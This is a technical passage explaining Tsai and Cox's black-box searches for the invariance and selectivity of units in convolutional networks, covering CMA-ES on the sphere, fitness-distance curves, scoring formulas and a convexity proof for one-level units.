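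They do this to save time. For a linear unit with 121 pixels and a maximum response of 1, a single white-noise image is nearly orthogonal to the unit's filter, so it typically produces a response within about 0.09 of zero. The best of 1,000 such images produces a response of about 0.29. Starting from the best pattern also makes the search less likely to begin in a region where a rectified unit gives only zeros.

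The Gaussian in CMA-ES covers the whole space of images, but the fixed-energy constraint allows only the sphere. Tsai and Cox therefore rescale each candidate just before they measure the response:

pₛ(x) = x / ‖x‖.

The unit receives pₛ(x), but CMA-ES updates its mean and covariance using the original x. Hansen notes that if the update used corrected candidates instead, they would not follow the Gaussian that the update rules assume, and the step size could shrink too fast or diverge.

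Hansen's method for handling constraints also evaluates the corrected point, but adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the original and corrected candidates. Tsai and Cox's formula has no such penalty, so nothing keeps m close to the sphere. If m drifts outward until it is twice as long, a step of the same size covers about half the angle.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, later developed SphereCMA, a variant of CMA-ES that searches on the sphere itself. It draws steps in the tangent space, projects them onto the sphere, and shrinks the angular step on a fixed schedule, because the automatic control of σ no longer works there. On their project page, *Develop High-Performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuronal Control*, they report a 7% higher maximum response than earlier versions of CMA-ES in simulations,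 but in the paper's abstract they write only that SphereCMA "competed well against CMA". Tsai and Cox's simple rescaling may therefore lower the peak response, but probably not by much.

The search for the optimal stimulus ends after 100N evaluations, or earlier if the spread of the candidates falls below a threshold. Tsai and Cox present 100N as a reasonable compromise between speed and quality, not as a derived limit.

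### Searching at a fixed angle

The path searches use the same algorithm with one more projection. Take a candidate x and remove its component along the optimal stimulus:

ẋ = x − ⟨x̂, x⟩·x̂.

What remains is orthogonal to x̂. Scale it to length 1 and mix it with x̂ in the proportions that give the required angle:

p_c(x) = cos(δ)·x̂ + sin(δ)·ẋ/‖ẋ‖.

Tsai and Cox call this a conic projection, since the images at one angle from x̂ lie on a cone. For example, with three pixels, let x̂ = (1, 0, 0) and let the candidate be (0.8, 0.36, 0.48). Removing the first component leaves (0, 0.36, 0.48), which has length 0.6, and scaling it to length 1 gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). For δ = 0.1π, the unit receives (0.951, 0.185, 0.247), which has length 1 and is exactly 18° from x̂. The same holds for any candidate CMA-ES proposes, so the algorithm is in effect searching only for w, the direction of change.

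The program searches at five angles in increasing order, from 0.1π to 0.5π, once maximising the response for the invariance path and once minimising it for the selectivity path. Each search has a budget of 20N evaluations. The search at 0.1π starts from x̂, and each later search starts from the image found at the previous angle.

That starting point gives no direction to follow, because ẋ is zero at x̂, so the projection isn't defined there, and the candidates scattered around x̂ have remainders in random directions. The search at 0.1π therefore has to find a good direction, and separate runs can find different ones. Later searches start with the direction already found, because the conic projection changes an image's angle but not its w. If the search at 0.2π finds nothing better, the path continues along the great circle from x̂ through the image at 0.1π.

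The angle must be fixed because x̂ is supposed to be the highest point, so a free search for high responses near it would climb back to it. Tsai and Cox set the distance and measure the response, whereas the earlier walks along great circles stopped at a set response and measured the distance. Setting the distance lets them compare any two units at the same angle. It also forces the search to explore more of the landscape, and they name this constraint as one of the main differences from the 2010 report by Erhan, Courville and Bengio.

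### Counting the evaluations

A run for one unit consists of the search for the optimal stimulus and ten path searches, five for each path. Tsai and Cox used patches of 11 × 11 pixels for units in one-level networks and 21 × 21 for units in two-level networks.

| | 121 pixels | 441 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal stimulus, 100N | 12,100 | 44,100 |
| Ten path searches, 20N each | 24,200 | 88,200 |
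| Total for one run | 36,300 | 132,300 |
| Distinct entries in the Hessian | 7,381 | 97,461 |

If the 1,000 starting patterns are not part of the budget, they add 1,000 evaluations to each total.

Tsai and Cox argue that the path searches reduce the number of measurements from order N² to order N because they avoid estimating the whole Hessian. This is true for large images, but it doesn't help much at the sizes they tested. Without gradients, estimating a Hessian from small finite steps takes roughly one evaluation per distinct entry, once the peak is known. For 121 pixels, that is less than a third of the evaluations needed for the ten path searches. The two methods need the same number at about 400 pixels, and at 441 the path searches need only about 10% fewer. For a colour image 227 pixels wide, AlexNet's input size, the path searches would need about 31 million evaluations, compared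 with about 12 billion for the Hessian.

The better argument for the path searches is that they go out to 90° and need no derivatives, so they avoid the weaknesses of the Hessian in deep networks.

The linear cost also depends on 20N evaluations being enough at every angle. Tsai and Cox say only that this budget "appears to be practically sufficient" in their work. At the default population size, it allows about 130 generations per angle for 121 pixels and 400 for 441, again far too few to learn a full covariance matrix. If a unit's landscape at some angle is so uneven that the algorithm needs the full matrix, the cost is of order N² rather than N.

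CMA-ES may work less well on larger problems. *Evolution With Purpose* (2026), a paper on fitting models of the whole brain, calls it highly effective in a moderate number of dimensions but probably less so in the high-dimensional problems of neuroscience, and uses a traditional genetic algorithm instead. The paper gives this as a reason for its choice and doesn't test it on vision units. Tsai and Cox also expected that their solver might not be good enough for deeper networks, but they say their framework doesn't depend on CMA-ES, so a better algorithm can replace it.

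### Local optima and breaks in the path

Hansen notes that CMA-ES can end in a local optimum, even though its step-size control prevents the candidates from bunching together too early. He recommends restarting the search with a larger population each time.

Tsai and Cox run the searches twice from different random starts. *Characterizing Visual Representations within Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tsai and Cox, 2016), a shorter version of the study, explains that they keep the better result. The second run doubles the budget to 72,600 evaluations for a small patch and 264,600 for a large one. They run the searches for 3,200 units of each kind, so the whole comparison could take up to about a billion evaluations.

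If a single run finds the highest peak half the time, running the search only twice still misses it for a quarter of the units. Keeping only the better result also discards useful information about how often the two runs agree. Tsai and Cox argue that the local optima they find are still informative.

They also checked the selectivity path by hand. The optimal stimuli of units in one-level networks are mostly Gabor patches, and rotating the stripes is the obvious way to lower the response. When they rotated the patches by hand, the response fell no faster than along the path the search had found. They conclude that the search had probably found the steepest fall for these units. A check like this can expose a failed search, but it can't rule out a steeper direction that nobody tried. It is stronger evidence for a simple unit than for a unit in a two-level network, where it's much less clear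 what to try.

In a small fraction of Tsai and Cox's searches, an image on the invariance path gave a higher response than the optimal stimulus. They attribute this to the landscapes having several peaks, and point out that the program does more optimisation as δ increases. By the time δ reaches 0.5π, the program has used another 100N evaluations on the invariance path, as many as in the original search, and in these cases it has reached a higher peak.

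For that unit, x̂ was only a local optimum, and the program measured every angle from the wrong centre. The unit may prefer a different image, so the high response far from x̂ is not evidence that it tolerates large changes around its favourite. Tsai and Cox reply that these cases made no noticeable difference to their statistics. That is plausible for averages over thousands of units, but it doesn't support a claim about one unit. A simple remedy would be to take the better image as the new x̂ and repeat the path searches.

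The problem does not arise when they apply the method to a group of units. There they start from a reference image x̃, such as a photograph of a face, and score each candidate by

exp(−‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖),

where f(x) is now the list of the group's responses. The score is 1 when all the responses match those to the reference image, and no image can score higher. Maximising the score at a fixed angle gives the change that the group registers least, and minimising it gives the change that it registers most.

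Another difficulty is that a path consists of only five images, and nothing forces neighbouring ones to be similar. If the best image at 0.4π uses one direction w and the best image at 0.5π uses an orthogonal one, their distances from x̂ differ by only 18°, but the images are 90° apart. Such a sequence jumps between separate regions of high response instead of following a single ridge.

Tsai and Cox start each search from the previous result partly to make the path more continuous. This helps, but it also makes the search more likely to stay on its current ridge when a higher one exists elsewhere at the new angle. They don't constrain the response between the five angles. Measuring it at a few points on the great circle between neighbouring images would take very little computation and would reveal any dip.

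### Using the search on real neurons

Tsai and Cox tested only artificial units, which respond identically to an image every time, whereas a neuron's response varies from one presentation to the next. They argue that CMA-ES can cope with this variation because it takes a weighted average of several candidates, so one response that is high by chance moves the mean only part of the way toward that candidate. It also helps that CMA-ES uses the order of the scores and not their absolute values. *Discovering new robust local search algorithms with neuro-evolution* (2025), which uses CMA-ES to train small networks on noisy scores, gives this as an advantage of the algorithm.

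However, Hansen reports that the step-size rule fails to find near-optimal values when the noise is very strong. For noisy problems, Hansen suggests larger populations and slower learning, both of which take more measurements.

Noise can also distort the two paths, and no ranking corrects this. If an experimenter records the highest response measured at each angle, that value is partly due to chance, and the invariance path looks flatter than it is. The lowest response is too low for the same reason, so the selectivity path looks steeper than it is. To correct this, the experimenter would have to show the final images again and use only the new measurements.

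Tsai and Cox expect the number of measurements to be small enough for experiments. If each presentation took a fifth of a second, one run without repeats would last about two hours for 121 pixels and more than seven hours for 441. The shorter run looks feasible, but the longer one would be hard to fit into a single recording session.

A neuron can also adapt during the search, responding less after many similar images in a row. CMA-ES shows increasingly similar images as it approaches a peak, so the response may drop just as the images are getting better. Tsai and Cox propose alternating between several searches so that successive images differ.

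They also link CMA-ES to spike-triggered covariance, a method that already works on neurons. In that method, an experimenter shows random images, collects the ones that made the neuron fire, and computes their covariance to find the patterns that affect its firing. CMA-ES similarly computes a covariance from the best-ranked candidates, but then draws the next images from the updated distribution. Wang and Ponce have since used black-box searches to find images that strongly drive visual neurons, though they searched over the 4,096 inputs of an image generator rather than over pixels. Their work supports searching for an optimal stimulus in real neurons, but it doesn't test the pixel-based path searches.

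## How to read a fitness-distance curve

For each unit, the path searches find the highest and the lowest response at each of five angles from the optimal stimulus. Plotting these responses against the angle gives two fitness-distance curves. Their heights are hard to interpret alone, because the response usually falls anyway as the optimal stimulus fades out of the image. Tsai and Cox therefore plot two more curves in the same diagram for comparison, one for random directions of change and one for a linear unit.

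### A plot from the study of genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm searches for a good solution by recombining and mutating a population of candidates, usually strings of zeros and ones. In 1995, Jones and Forrest proposed a way to judge how hard a problem is for such an algorithm, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*. For each of many strings, they record the fitness and the distance from the best string, which is the number of positions at which the two strings differ. They then compute the correlation

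r = cov(F, D) / (σ_F σ_D),

where F stands for the fitnesses, D for the distances, and σ for a standard deviation. If fitness rises steadily towards the best string, r is close to −1 and the algorithm only has to follow the rise.

Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, lists thresholds for interpreting the correlation between fitness and distance from the optimum. A value below −0.15 means the problem is easy, and a value above 0.15 means it is misleading, because fitness rises away from the optimum. Between these thresholds, the correlation is inconclusive and the researcher has to look at a scatter plot of fitness against distance. In one problem from Jones's thesis, the correlation is 1 for half of the strings and −1 for the other half. The overall correlation is zero, but the points in the scatter plot form a clear X.

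Altenberg also built a problem whose difficulty neither the correlation nor the scatter plot predicts. The fitness of a string falls with the number of switches between 0 and 1 along it. Swapping every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 leaves the number of switches unchanged, so strings near the optimum are no fitter on average than strings far from it. The correlation is practically zero and the scatter plot shows no pattern, wrongly suggesting that the problem is hard. A genetic algorithm that only recombined strings found the optimum in all 200 runs for strings of 24 bits. For 50 bits it succeeded in 41% of runs, after trying about a billionth of all possible strings. The prediction was correct when Altenberg instead measured distance by the number of recombinations needed to reach the optimum.

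*Global Characterization of the CEC 2005 Fitness Landscapes Using Fitness-Distance Analysis* (Müller and Sbalzarini, 2011) applied the method to continuous landscapes, using random points and straight-line distance. On standard test functions, the correlation distinguished one broad funnel from a needle in a haystack. It could not distinguish smooth, single-optimum functions stretched in some directions from functions with many local optima. That would be a serious defect for studying units, because invariance appears as a peak stretched in some directions. The correlation is still used elsewhere. For example, *ExaTune* (2026) defines it for hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training a model.

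### What Tsai and Cox changed

Tsai and Cox also plot fitness against distance, but their fitness is the response of one unit and their distance is the angle δ from the optimal stimulus. They find the optimal stimulus first, or at least a good candidate for it, and use the curve to describe the unit rather than to predict how hard a search will be. This avoids one objection to the original method. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) points out that the correlation can't predict whether a search will find the optimum if computing it requires already knowing the optimum.

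They also replace the random sample with searches at fixed angles. For patches of 121 pixels, about 95% of random images lie at an angle of 80° to 100° from any given image. A scatter plot of random images would therefore be a narrow column around 0.5π (90°), with almost no points near the peak.

A single correlation would also be of little use for the complex unit, which pools two Gabor patches. The unit responds equally to an image and to its negative, and if the image is at angle δ, the negative is at π − δ. The correlation over the whole sphere is so exactly zero, for the same reason as in Altenberg's problem. Separate curves for the highest and lowest responses avoid this cancellation.

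Altenberg's point about the choice of distance still applies. The angle compares two images pixel by pixel, so a quarter-cycle shift of a Gabor patch counts as the largest distance in the diagram. A curve that stays high out to 0.5π shows that the unit tolerates a large change in the pixels, though the change may look small to a person.

### The four curves

Tsai and Cox, in their 2016 version, first divide every response by the response to the optimal stimulus. This gives the normalised response, f̂(x) = f(x)/f(x̂), which is 1 at the start of every curve. The diagram can then show:

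- the invariance curve, f̂(x⁺(δ)), the highest response found at each angle;
- the selectivity curve, f̂(x⁻(δ)), the lowest response found at each angle;
- the random-walk curve, the response to cos(δ)·x̂ + sin(δ)·w, where w is a random image of length 1 orthogonal to x̂;
- the cosine baseline, cos(δ).

In other work a random walk changes direction at every step. Here it keeps one random w and follows a great circle.

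The baseline comes from a linear unit, f(x) = ⟨k, x⟩, with images of length 1. Its optimal stimulus is the filter scaled to that length, x̂ = k/‖k‖, and the response to it is ‖k‖. For an image at angle δ,

f(x) = cos(δ)·⟨k, x̂⟩ + sin(δ)·⟨k, w⟩.

Since w is orthogonal to x̂, it is also orthogonal to k, and the second term is zero. The response is therefore ‖k‖cos(δ), and dividing by the peak response gives cos(δ). This doesn't depend on the length of the filter, the number of pixels or the direction w, so the best, worst and random directions all produce the same curve.

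The baseline is therefore the loss from fading out x̂ alone. If a curve lies above it, the image that fades in usually contributes to the response. If a curve lies below it, the new image may be suppressing the unit, but a steep output function can have the same effect.

### A unit with two filters

Consider the unit

f(x) = √((a·x)² + (b·x)²),

where a and b are images of length 1 that are orthogonal to each other, and the patch has 121 pixels. This is the square root of the complex unit's response if a and b are the two Gabor patches. Every image on the circle through a and b gives the maximum response of 1, and the search will find one of them. Call that one a.

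Any direction w orthogonal to a has some component β along b, between −1 and 1. The response at angle δ is then

√(cos²(δ) + β²sin²(δ)).

The best choice, β = 1 or β = −1, gives √(cos²(δ) + sin²(δ)) = 1 at every angle, so the invariance curve is flat. The worst choice, β = 0, gives cos(δ), so the selectivity curve lies exactly on the baseline.

For a random direction, β is small. The space orthogonal to a has 120 dimensions, and the squares of the 120 components of w add up to 1, so each square is 1/120 on average. A typical response is therefore about √(cos²(δ) + sin²(δ)/120).

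| Angle | Invariance curve | Random walk | Selectivity curve and baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1π | 1 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| 0.2π | 1 | 0.811 | 0.809 |
| 0.3π | 1 | 0.592 | 0.588 |
| 0.4π | 1 | 0.321 | 0.309 |
| 0.5π | 1 | 0.091 | 0 |

(The random-walk values are root mean squares. The plain average at 0.5π is slightly lower, 0.073.)

A unit that is completely invariant in one direction thus looks almost linear when tested in random directions. A direction keeps at least half the response at 0.5π only if its β is at least 0.5 in size, which is true of about one random direction in 200 million. Tsai and Cox allow 2,420 evaluations at each angle for a patch of this size. If an experimenter used them all on random directions, the best response would typically be about 0.3. The search can reach 1 because it builds on each small improvement in β.

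### What the gaps show

The gap between the invariance curve and the random walk measures how much more of the unit's response is preserved by moving in the best direction than in a random one. In the two-filter unit, this gap grows from 0.05 at 0.1π to 0.91 at 0.5π. If both curves stay high, the unit tolerates almost any change, as would a unit that responds equally to every image.

The gap between the random walk and the selectivity curve shows whether some particular change lowers the unit's response more than noise does. In the two-filter unit this gap is never more than 0.09, so the worst pattern lowers the response barely more than noise does.

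A unit with a suppressive filter behaves differently. Let

f(x) = max(0, a·x − |c·x|),

where c is orthogonal to a and might be a pattern of stripes at right angles to those in a. The optimal stimulus is again a. At 0.2π the best direction avoids c and gives the baseline value, 0.809, and a random direction gives 0.766 on average. The search for the lowest response finds c and gets 0.221. Fading out a accounts for a loss of 0.19, and fading in c accounts for another 0.59. This unit has no invariance beyond the baseline, but it is strongly selective. Tsai and Cox use the same gap to judge whether a unit's selectivity is more than sensitivity to noise.

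Neither gap proves that training has produced anything. That takes a comparison with random units, like the one that Berkes and Wiskott made.

The random-walk curve also depends on the size of the patch. Tsai and Cox call the diagram a "generalized tuning curve" and describe it as insensitive to the number of dimensions. This holds for three of the two-filter unit's curves, but the random-walk curve at 0.5π drops from 0.091 for 121 pixels to 0.048 for 441. The difference is small here, but two random-walk curves are strictly comparable only for patches of the same size.

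### One number for each curve

To compare thousands of units, Tsai and Cox reduce each curve to a score. They take the arccosine of the normalised response, which converts it into the angle at which a linear unit would respond equally strongly. A response of 0.8, for example, corresponds to 37°. If a unit still gives 0.8 at 54°, it is 17° better than a linear unit. The invariance score adds up these differences over all angles:

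∫ |arccos(f̂(x⁺(δ))) − δ| dδ, from δ = 0 to π/2.

The selectivity score is the same integral with x⁻ in place of x⁺. Both are zero for a linear unit.

Tsai and Cox scale the scores differently in the two versions of the paper. In the 2015 version, they divide the integral by π/2, call the result a "path potential" and say that it lies between 0 and 1. In the 2016 version, they give no divisor but still describe the scores as normalised areas.

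Neither formula gives scores that range from 0 to 1. For a perfectly flat invariance curve, the arccosine is zero everywhere, so the integral is the area under δ, which is π²/8, or about 1.23. Dividing by π/2 gives π/4, or about 0.79, which is an average advantage of 45° in radians. A selectivity curve that drops to zero at once has the same limit. The right divisor is therefore π²/8, as long as responses stay between 0 and 1. Negative responses can push the selectivity score higher. The mistake may affect only the printed formulas, because Tsai and Cox say they scaled all measures to limits of 0 and 1 before comparing networks. A constant divisor also cannot change which unit scores higher.

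For groups of units there is no obvious baseline, so the 2015 version takes the score from the group searches and averages it over all angles:

exp(−‖f(x⁺(δ)) − f(x̂)‖).

This average can reach 1, but it depends on the scale of the responses. If every unit in the group responded twice as strongly, the differences would double and the score would fall, even though the group would tolerate the same images.

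### Where the scores mislead

The formula for single units has problems that rescaling does not fix. The values below were calculated from the formula and are not results or claims of Tsai and Cox. The percentages use the corrected maximum of π²/8.

| Unit | Highest response at angle δ | Invariance score | Share of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | cos(δ) | 0 | 0% |
| Two filters, the second at half strength | √(cos²(δ) + ¼sin²(δ)) | 0.26 | 21% |
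| Linear, then squared | cos²(δ) | 0.28 | 23% |
| Linear, with a threshold at 90% of its peak | max(0, 10cos(δ) − 9) | 0.86 | 70% |
| Two equal filters | 1 | 1.23 | 100% |
| Infinitely narrow peak | 0 | 1.23 | 100% |

Squaring a unit's positive outputs keeps the images in the same order, but it raises the selectivity score from 0 to 0.28 because cos²(δ) lies below cos(δ). The two-filter unit's score also rises from 0 to 0.28 when its square root is left out, although its best and worst images stay the same. It is reasonable to count the steeper response as a real property of the unit if selectivity means how sharply the output changes, since the next layer receives the squared value. The score then depends on the output function as well as on the patterns the unit detects.

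The invariance score also rises to 0.28, because the squared unit's highest and lowest responses are the same. The absolute value in the formula causes this by counting a curve below the baseline as if it were above it. The problem is obvious with the threshold unit, an ordinary rectified unit that subtracts 90% of its largest possible sum, so its response reaches zero at 26° in every direction. Its invariance score is more than three times that of the unit with a half-strength second filter, which still gives half its peak response at 90°. In the limit, a unit that responds only to its exact optimal stimulus gets the same perfect score as one that responds fully up to 90°.

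Leaving out the absolute value would fix this. Invariance would use δ − arccos(f̂), and selectivity would use arccos(f̂) − δ. The threshold unit's invariance score would then be −0.86, correctly indicating that it is less tolerant than a linear unit. Squaring would still affect the result.

Plotting the curves reveals both problems. For the squared unit and the threshold unit, the invariance, selectivity and random-walk curves all coincide below the baseline, which shows that the response depends only on the distance from x̂. If a unit really has a suppressive pattern, the selectivity curve falls below the random-walk curve. An increasing output function can stretch or shrink that gap, but it can't reverse the order of the curves, provided the random-walk curve shows the median response rather than the mean.

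The formula also fails for the few units whose invariance curve rises above 1 because the original search missed a higher peak. No angle has a cosine greater than 1. Tsai and Cox don't explain how they scored these units. Setting such responses to 1 would give the unit the maximum invariance score at that angle, even though its curve starts from the wrong image. The error is easy to see on a plot, where the curve rises above its starting point.

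### How many invariant directions there are

The invariance curve follows only the best direction, so a unit that tolerates one kind of change can have the same flat curve as a unit that tolerates ten. Tsai and Cox's capacity measure is meant to distinguish such units. They run the search for the highest response 20 times at 0.1π and use the 20 resulting images as the columns of a matrix. The capacity is the nuclear norm of this matrix, the sum of its singular values. The singular values measure how strongly the images extend along each of a set of orthogonal directions.

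The nuclear norm gives weak directions little weight. The rank of the matrix, which counts the independent directions, wouldn't work because small errors in the searches would make almost any 20 images independent.

With images of length 1, 20 identical solutions have a single singular value of √20, so the capacity is 4.5. Different solutions raise the capacity, but only to a limited extent, because every image at an angle of 0.1π from the optimal stimulus x̂ still has a component of 0.95 along it. If the solutions are spread evenly over k orthogonal directions and over both sides of x̂ in each, the capacity is √20·cos(0.1π) + √(20k)·sin(0.1π), which gives 5.6 for one direction, 6.2 for two, 7.3 for five and 8.6 for ten. The capacity therefore grows with the number of invariant directions but isn't equal to it. It also depends on chance: the two-filter unit has one invariant direction, and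 its capacity can be anything from 4.5, if all runs end on the same side of the optimal stimulus, to 5.6, if half end on each side.

A high capacity can also mean that the search found no real invariance. A linear unit responds equally in every direction at 0.1π, so 20 runs end in 20 roughly random directions. These are nearly orthogonal in a space of 120 dimensions, and the capacity comes to about 10, which is higher than for a unit with ten real invariances. Tsai and Cox had a similar problem with groups of units, where poorly performing networks tended to have higher capacities, mainly because their search results were noisier. The responses to the 20 images can reveal such a case, because at 0.1π a linear unit keeps 0.951 of its peak response in every direction, while a fully invariant unit keeps all of it in the directions the search found.

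## One-layer and two-layer networks compared

Tsai and Cox used their searches to find out why deeper networks recognise images better than shallow ones, and why some networks of the same depth do better than others. They built 100 networks with one level and 100 with two, and searched around the optimal stimuli of 32 units in each, giving 3,200 units of each kind. The biggest difference was that two-level units were far more selective than one-level units, which were no more selective than a linear unit. The result for one-level units follows almost entirely from the arithmetic of the network, so it would hold for trained filters too.

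### The 200 networks

Each level in these networks consists of convolution, rectification and pooling. The design goes back to *A High-Throughput Screening Approach* (2009), in which Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues generated 7,500 networks with randomly chosen settings, let their filters adapt to video, and kept the networks that were best at telling cars from planes. In *Beyond Simple Features*, Pinto and Cox saved time by skipping the learning and filling the filters with random numbers. They screened 5,915 two-layer and 6,917 three-layer networks on photographs of faces. The accuracy of the three-layer networks ranged from chance to more than 80%.

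Tsai and Cox generated their networks in much the same way. For each network, they chose the widths of the filters and pooling windows at random from 3, 5, 7 and 9 positions. Pooling takes the average, the root of the summed squares, or something close to the maximum. The first level of a two-level network has between 8 and 64 filters. Receptive fields are 11 × 11 pixels for one-level units and 21 × 21 pixels for two-level units.

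The task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The 6,000 pairs came from LFW-a, a public collection of unposed face photographs that have been aligned. For each network, a linear classifier was trained on nine tenths of the pairs, using the top units' responses across both images, and tested on the rest. Accuracy ranged from about 66% to 78%, where guessing gives 50%. The two-level networks did better on average (p = 0.008) and their best network beat the best one-level network (p < 0.001), but the two groups overlapped a lot.

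*On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) compared random, untrained filters with trained ones in 11 network designs that differed in the sizes of their filters and pooling windows. On small greyscale photographs in ten classes, the best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy and the best random one 53.2%. Training improved every design, but many trained networks did worse than random networks with a better design. Designs that did well with random filters also tended to do well after training. Random networks are therefore a reasonable way to study the effect of the design, though not the effect of training.

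### Stripes, noise and deformed shapes

The optimal stimuli of one-level units mostly look like Gabor patches or some other single texture, while those of two-level units combine several textures. The searches for two-level units also took less direct routes. In many, the response fell before it rose to the peak, which Tsai and Cox take as a sign that the landscape is more complicated.

The paths differ even more. For one-level units, the invariance path usually slides the stripes, as it does for the complex unit. The selectivity path fades into meaningless noise, and the response falls at the same rate for every unit. For two-level units, both paths deform the shapes in the image.

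Saxe and colleagues had already explained, for a similar unit, why a filter of random numbers responds most strongly to regular stripes. Their unit applies one filter at every position, squares the results and adds them up. Any image is a sum of gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes with a certain width, orientation and phase. Convolution multiplies the strength of each grating by a factor that depends on the filter. If the factor is 3 for one grating and 2 for another, an image that splits one unit of energy equally between them gives a response of (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5, while an image with all its energy in the first gives 9. The best image is therefore the single grating that the filter passes most strongly. Its phase doesn't matter, because the unit adds up the squares over all positions.

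This is exact only for circular convolution, in which the filter wraps around at the edge of the patch. For ordinary convolution, Saxe and colleagues prove that some grating comes within 4s³‖k‖²/n of the best possible response, where s is the width of the filter k and n is the width of the patch. The response can't exceed s²‖k‖², so the bound is informative only if n is more than 4s. The patches in Tsai and Cox's study were 11 pixels wide, and even the smallest filter, 3 pixels wide, would need a patch wider than 12. The searches found stripes anyway, so the explanation is probably right at these sizes too.

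To compare the two kinds of unit, Tsai and Cox used the scores for invariance, selectivity and capacity, and added one for the complexity of the optimal stimulus. This score is the sum of the strengths of all the gratings in the image. Since the energy is fixed, the sum is smallest when one grating has all the energy. If four gratings share the energy equally, each has half the strength that a single grating would have, and the sum doubles.

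The 2015 version expresses each difference as d′, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The 2016 version uses the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows without limit as their overlap shrinks to zero. The last column of this table is calculated from d′, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

| Score | d′ | Bhattacharyya distance | Chance that a random two-level unit outscores a random one-level unit |
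| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity | 1.63 | 0.39 | 88% |
| Invariance | 0.42 | 0.07 | 62% |
| Selectivity | 4.73 | 6.42 | over 99.9% |
| Capacity | 3.67 | 1.27 | 99.5% |

All four differences have p < 0.001, but this overstates the certainty because the 3,200 units are not independent. The 32 units of one network share their filter and pooling sizes, and in a two-level network they also share the first level. If each network counted only once, the difference in invariance would be about three standard errors, which is probably still real but small. The differences in selectivity and capacity are too large for this dependence to matter.

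### Why one-level units score zero on selectivity

On the fitness-distance diagram, the average selectivity curve of the one-level units lies exactly on the cosine baseline. Tsai and Cox present this as a surprising empirical result. The derivation below, which is not in either version of their paper, proves it for a simplified one-level unit.

Let kᵢ be the filter placed at position i in the patch. The unit computes max(0, ⟨kᵢ, x⟩) for every position in its pooling window and then combines the results by taking their average, the root of their summed squares, or their maximum. Call the response f(x). It has two properties:

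- f(tx) = t·f(x) for any t ≥ 0. If the contrast doubles, every filter output doubles, and so does the response.
- f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y). A negative filter output for one image can cancel a positive one for the other if the images are added first, but not after rectification has set it to zero. Pooling preserves the inequality.

A function with these two properties is convex, and it can always be written as the maximum of a set of linear functions:

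f(x) = max ⟨q, x⟩, where q ranges over some set of filters.

With max pooling, for example, the set contains the shifted copies of the filter and an all-zero filter. With average pooling, it contains every average in which some of the shifted copies are replaced by zeros.

One of these linear functions, with filter q, gives the maximum at the optimal stimulus x̂, so ⟨q, x̂⟩ = f(x̂). For every other image x, ⟨q, x⟩ is at most f(x), because f is the maximum over the whole set.

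Now q must point in the same direction as x̂. If it didn't, the image q/‖q‖ would give this linear function a higher value than x̂ does. The unit's response to q/‖q‖ would be at least that high, so x̂ would not be the optimal stimulus. Therefore q = f(x̂)·x̂, and for any image at angle δ,

f(x) ≥ ⟨q, x⟩ = f(x̂)·⟨x̂, x⟩ = f(x̂)·cos(δ).

The response can't fall below the baseline in any direction. This also holds if the search finds only a local peak, because q has no slope along the sphere there either.

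Moving from x̂ towards a direction w that is orthogonal to all the shifted filters also reaches the baseline. As x̂ fades out and w fades in, every filter output shrinks by the factor cos(δ), so the response is exactly f(x̂)·cos(δ). To fill a field 11 pixels wide, a filter 3 pixels wide needs a pooling window 9 positions wide, and a filter 9 pixels wide needs a window 3 positions wide. The window therefore contains between 9 and 81 positions. The patch has 121 dimensions, so at least 40 independent directions are orthogonal to all the shifted filters. As with the complex unit, these directions all lower the response equally fast, so the search returns an arbitrary mixture of them. This explains why the selectivity paths are noisy and decline at the same rate.

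The proof doesn't use the filters' values, so training the filters would not change the result. But it depends on the unit's other computations, which might differ between the networks and the simplified unit.

A bias breaks the first property, which is why the earlier unit with a high threshold fell far below the baseline. The networks of Pinto and Cox have no bias, but some of them cap filter outputs at 1, which breaks convexity. For example, a unit might add the outputs of two orthogonal filters, each of length √2, after capping each output at 1. Its optimal stimulus is an equal mixture of the two filters, which brings both outputs exactly to 1. Moving 18° towards one filter leaves that filter's output at 1 but lowers the other's, so the response drops to 82% of the peak, compared with 95% on the baseline. In 2016, Tsai and Cox mention only ordinary rectification, which has no upper limit.

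Divisive normalisation is harder to rule out. Pinto and Cox's design divides each value by the strength of its neighbours, both in the input image and after every pooling step. A pattern that the filters don't respond to can therefore still lower the response, because any contrast it adds to the neighbourhood increases the divisor. The 2016 description of the networks doesn't mention normalisation and takes the responses directly after pooling, but the 2015 version includes normalisation in every level. In the 2015 version, Tsai and Cox also report that the optimal stimuli had flat grey borders and that dots placed in these borders lowered the response. In preliminary tests, this effect disappeared when they removed an early normalisation step.

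So the proof may not cover the exact networks used in the experiments. But the measured selectivity curve still overlaps the baseline completely, so normalisation can't have made much difference to the one-level units along these paths.

### What a selectivity of zero means

A one-level unit whose optimal stimulus is a Gabor patch responds less when the stripes rotate, so it is selective for orientation in the usual sense. It scores zero only because a linear unit would do the same.

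Field and Vilanker make this distinction for sensory neurons. They call preference for a particular stimulus "basic selectivity", which a linear neuron also has. "Hyper-selectivity" is the relative drop in the response around that stimulus, whatever the stimulus is. They find it in models with sparse coding or gain control, and in some models that alternate linear and nonlinear steps. Gain control divides, much like the normalisation that has to be excluded from the proof. Tsai and Cox use "selectivity" to mean something close to hyper-selectivity.

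The difference also shows in the shape of the surface on which a unit's response is constant. For a linear unit, this surface is a plane. The proof implies that for a one-level unit, the surface can only be flat or curve towards the origin (a plain grey image). For a hyper-selective unit, it curves away from the origin, because an image that deviates from the best pattern needs extra contrast to produce the same response.

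*Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* measures such surfaces in networks whose units inhibit each other. The surfaces curve away from the origin, and the units are more selective than those of comparison models without this curvature. The surfaces also predict the directions in which an adversarial attack, a small change designed to mislead the network, will alter the image. The study presents evidence that the curvature forces an attacker to make larger changes. *FP-nets as novel deep networks inspired by vision* applies the idea to units in deep image classifiers, also because hyper-selectivity may make a network more robust.

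### How a second level produces selectivity

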